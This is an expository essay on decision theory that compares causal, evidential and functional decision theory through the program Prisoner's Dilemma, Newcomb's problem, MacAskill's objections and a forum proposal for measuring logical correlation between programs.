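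The twins' programs don't need identical text for the argument to work. If one program had an extra line that did nothing, the players would still reach the same conclusion. But the programs must share more than an answer, as the following program shows.

```
program u, input: the payoffs of a game
    if mutual cooperation pays more than mutual defection: return C
    return D
```

With our payoffs, u cooperates, and so do a copy of u and the program "return C". If u's comparison had led it to defect, the copy would have defected too, and u would have earned 1. "Return C" would still have cooperated, and u would have earned 4. The twin argument therefore applies when u plays its copy but not when it plays "return C", even though both programs cooperate, as u does.

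### Newcomb's problem

A predictor can take the place of the twin. In a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

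If the predictor is right 99% of the time, players who take one box get $990,000 on average, and players who take both get $11,000. But the predictor has already left, and whatever is in the opaque box, taking both yields $1,000 more. The averages favour taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Lewis argues in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. Our payoffs fit this description exactly if each player has a transparent box containing 1 and an opaque box that contains 3 if the other player cooperates and is empty otherwise. Cooperating means taking only the opaque box, which yields 3 or 0, and defecting means taking both, which yields 4 or 1.

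A predictor needs to share much less with the player than a twin does. The player's program might play chess and translate French, but the predictor's program only has to give the same answer about the boxes. The predictor also doesn't have to solve the undecidable problem of whether two programs are functionally equivalent. If she has the player's program and it halts on the box problem, she can run it once.

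### Functional decision theory

Under causal decision theory, a player should choose the act that would cause the best results, while under evidential decision theory, a player should choose the act that would be the best news. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that players instead treat a choice as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would give the best results. If other people or machines compute the same function, their behaviour counts among those results.

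Yudkowsky and Soares's main analogy is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the world. If one correctly shows that 6288 + 1048 = 7336, the other will show 7336 too, although neither affects the other. They say that two systems computing the same function "subjunctively depend" on it. Twins subjunctively depend on the same decision function, and so does a predictor with an accurate model of the player. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) similarly treats players as instances of an algorithm, and a player who imagines a different output imagines it for every instance.

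Functional and causal decision theorists calculate in similar ways, both starting with a diagram of what depends on what. A causal decision theorist sets the variable for the act to each option in turn and updates only what the act causes. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, the expected payoff is $1,000,000p for taking one box and $1,000,000p + $1,000 for taking both. A functional decision theorist instead sets the variable for the function's output and updates both the act and the prediction, so p is 0.99 for taking one box and 0.01 for taking both.

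Functional and evidential decision theory lead to the same choice here, but not in the smoking lesion problem. In this imaginary case, a lesion both makes people enjoy smoking and causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| Evidential | Take one box | Don't smoke |
| Functional | Take one box | Smoke |

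Under standard evidential decision theory, smoking is bad news because it suggests that the smoker has the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the lesion doesn't depend on the decision function, because it doesn't model or predict the decision. They compare this to two calculators that both happen to be pink. If one had been green, the other would still have been pink.

A difficulty with the theory is that a function can't have a different output on the same input. If a player's decision function returns C on some input, asking what would happen if it returned D is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call such conditionals counterpossibles. Kocurek points out in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory needs an account of them, which its supporters admit they don't have. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians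 reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that players need only a small part of this ability.

The program game avoids the difficulty because players choose which programs to submit. To consider defecting, a player only has to imagine submitting a different program, which is possible.

### Correlation and control

Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, defends the standard case for defection and criticises a relative of the twin argument, the question "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" Binmore answers, "I am not everybody; I am just me." If a person's behaviour won't affect what others do, it doesn't matter what would happen if it did. Applied to twins, the objection is that the twin argument treats a correlation between the twins' choices as if one twin controlled the other's choice.

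According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims to produce a good outcome and not just evidence of one. Causal decision theorists therefore hold that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what players will do, not to how they decide, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box.

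They also argue that causal decision theorists have to treat the two puzzles differently. Before the prediction, a causal decision theorist would sign a binding contract to take one box, because signing would cause the predictor to fill that box. The same person would refuse a contract never to smoke, because signing it wouldn't prevent cancer.

This doesn't show that a player without a contract should take one box. Signing affects the prediction, but the later choice does not. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, makes a related distinction between the best act and the best sort of person to be. Defecting might be the right act even if it is better to be a cooperative person, for example because other people can tell who is cooperative.

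A stronger argument against causal decision theory is that it can lead a player to accept a losing bet. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a forum post, cites a 2021 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer for this result. Suppose a player may buy one of two boxes for $1 or buy nothing. A predictor who is right 75% of the time has put $3 in each box that she expected the player not to buy. The chosen box contains $3 only if she was wrong, so buying one returns 75 cents on average. But she expected the player to buy at most one box, so at least one contains $3. A causal decision theorist treats the contents as fixed, gives one of the boxes at least a 50% chance of containing $3, and expects it to return at least $1.50.

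The player therefore loses 25 cents on average, and can keep losing if the offer is repeated. This is good evidence that players shouldn't ignore reliable predictions of their own choices. It doesn't favour functional over evidential decision theory, since both would decline the bet.

### Predictors that compute something else

MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't need to compute the player's function. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the predictor can do better than chance by asking where the player comes from. Functional decision theory would then seem to treat that success as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill argues that this removes much of the theory's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

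This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes one box just because people who do so are richer on average. But taking both boxes seems right if the predictor looks only at nationality. An English player already knows their nationality, so taking one box neither changes the prediction nor gives them any further evidence about it.

MacAskill also objects that predictors can range by tiny degrees from a simple physical process to a sophisticated reasoner, so the theory's advice must switch abruptly somewhere in that range. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* accepts this and gives different advice for different predictors.

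| How the predictor works | Advice |
|---|---|
| Looks only at nationality | Take both boxes |
| Relies on a shrewd person's intuition | Usually take both boxes |
| Simulates the player | Take one box |
| Simulates a player who can recognise the simulation | Take one box in the simulation and both in reality |

In the last case, the player and the simulation compute the same function but receive different inputs, so they can act differently. Sharing a function guarantees the same choice only when the inputs match too.

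### Choices that almost never arise

A predictor may also need to know what a player would do in a situation that never occurs. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if she predicts that the player would take just that box after seeing both full. If she predicts that the player would take both, the player finds the second box empty and never faces the choice the predictor considered. Functional decision theory recommends taking only the second box, even when both are visibly full.

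MacAskill's Bomb example makes this kind of advice look much worse. A player must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will kill the player if they take it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor who is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases simulated the player's choice, predicted Right, and therefore put the bomb in Left. Functional decision theory recommends Left. MacAskill objects that a player who knows exactly what each option leads to should take the better one.

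Defenders reply that people who would take Left in this situation almost never find a bomb there, and so save $100. On average, this policy is better unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶. *Pragmatic FDT* compares it to a company's policy of refusing to pay ransoms so that extortionists leave the company alone.

Game theorists have the same disagreement over threats that would harm the player who carried them out. Subgame perfection requires a sensible choice after every history, however unlikely, so it would require the player to take Right. A policy of taking Left does better on average, but a player who can already see the bomb has no obvious reason to care about averages over cases that didn't happen.

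### Which function does a calculator compute?

Functional decision theory also assumes that we can tell which function a physical process computes. MacAskill doubts this, and imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. For 2 + 2, our calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. The calculators compute different functions if the minus sign means the same in both countries, but they compute the same function in different notation if the foreign minus sign marks positive numbers.

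MacAskill argues that whether a process computes a given function depends only on our interpretation. If he is right, whether a predictor's simulation computes the player's function also depends on interpretation, and so does the theory's advice.

*Pragmatic FDT* replies that two functions f and g are equivalent for practical purposes if relabelling can turn one into the other. That is, there are reversible relabellings, a for the inputs and b for the outputs, such that b(f(x)) = g(a(x)) for every relevant input x. For the calculators, a changes nothing and b reverses the sign.

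This seems a good answer to the calculator example. Suppose a player's twin always makes the opposite move. Swapping C and D turns one player's function into the other's, so we could describe them as computing the same function in different notation. The player doesn't need to decide whether this description is correct. A player who cooperates will get 0 because the twin defects, and one who defects will get 4 because the twin cooperates, so by the twin argument's reasoning the player should defect.

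The reply is less successful against MacAskill's further worry that a process may compute many functions under different interpretations. If some part of the US economy happened to match a player's decision function, imagining a different choice would mean imagining a different economy. *Pragmatic FDT* answers that players should consider only matches they can find, test and use, and that nobody has found one like this. This is sensible practical advice, but it leaves open which processes really depend on the player's function.

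### The same function for different reasons

Even if we always knew which function a process computed, sharing a function would not be enough for the twin argument. Suppose program u receives only the payoffs of Prisoner's Dilemmas, and cooperates if mutual cooperation has a higher payoff than mutual defection. This is true of every Prisoner's Dilemma, so u always cooperates and is functionally equivalent to "return C". By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, both programs depend on the same function. Yet "return C" would have cooperated whatever the result of u's comparison.

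We can separate these two programs by giving them a different game, where mutual defection has a higher payoff. Program u then defects, while "return C" still cooperates. But this test doesn't always work. A program that defects only if it finds positive whole numbers with a³ + b³ = c³ agrees with "return C" on every input because no such numbers exist, although "return C" doesn't rely on that fact.

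We might therefore require twins to use the same algorithm, which is stricter than requiring them to compute the same function but less strict than requiring them to have the same program text. Blass and colleagues argue that no precise relation of "same algorithm" exists, partly because whether two programs use the same algorithm depends on our purpose. In one of their examples, a program can either store the whole result of a long calculation or save memory by repeating the calculation whenever it needs another symbol of the result. Someone with very little memory would call these different algorithms, while someone with plenty of memory and time might consider the difference a detail.

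One of their chains of small changes connects two quite different ways of sorting exam papers. The marker divides the papers into piles, sorts each pile by inserting papers one at a time, then merges the piles in pairs. With 64 papers, the marker sorts entirely by insertion if there is one pile and entirely by merging if there are 64.

Suppose two players reason alike except that they sort their options with different pile sizes. It would be strange for one of them to defect because of this difference, since the pile size doesn't affect the result. The twin argument depends on whether the other player's choice would change along with one's own. Two players could meet this condition with different algorithms, and perhaps to different degrees.

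### Comparing the steps

*Logical Correlation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to measure the connection between two programs' decisions by comparing their traces, the records of everything in their memory after each step. The post's intuition is that a player has little influence over another program if that program produces the same output for completely different reasons and a slight change in the input would make its output very different.

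The post's first formula measures the distance between two programs as

d + 1 − e^(−S),

where d is the difference between their outputs and S is the total difference between their traces. The comparison starts from the last step and works backwards, giving earlier steps less weight. A distance of 0 means the strongest possible correlation. If two programs have the same output, the distance is about 0.63 when S = 1 and about 0.95 when S = 3, but always below 1. Two copies of u therefore have a distance of 0, while u and "return C" are further apart.

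The author calls this formula naive and describes several problems with it:

- A program that runs another program and then reverses every symbol of its output counts as very different from the original, although its output depends entirely on the original's.
- A program that does the same work as another but with left and right reversed in memory also counts as very different.
- The formula compares the contents of memory without asking which parts influence the output.
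- It can't compare two programs without running them.

The third problem also makes the formula sensitive to some padding. Program q's count would increase its distance from program p, even though the count never affects a move.

The post's second formula measures how much each part of memory contributes to the output, so an unused count would contribute nothing. It also allows one program's memory to be rearranged before the comparison, to deal with programs that work in reverse. But the author worries that this could make quite dissimilar programs look alike. The formula still treats two programs as different if one computes the left half of its output first and the other starts with the right half.

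One commenter asks why logical correlation should be a distance, since ordinary correlations can be negative. This objection seems important because a distance would put a twin who always makes the opposite move far from the player, along with unrelated programs, even though this twin is just as predictable as a copy.

Another commenter argues that programs coordinate by following the result of a third computation that both run, much as two people might follow the same contract, and that they almost never control each other. On this view, two players can differ in everything else if they share that computation and act on its result. Howard's programs that compare only a shared subroutine fit this description. They face the same problem as before, since an opponent can run the subroutine and then defect.
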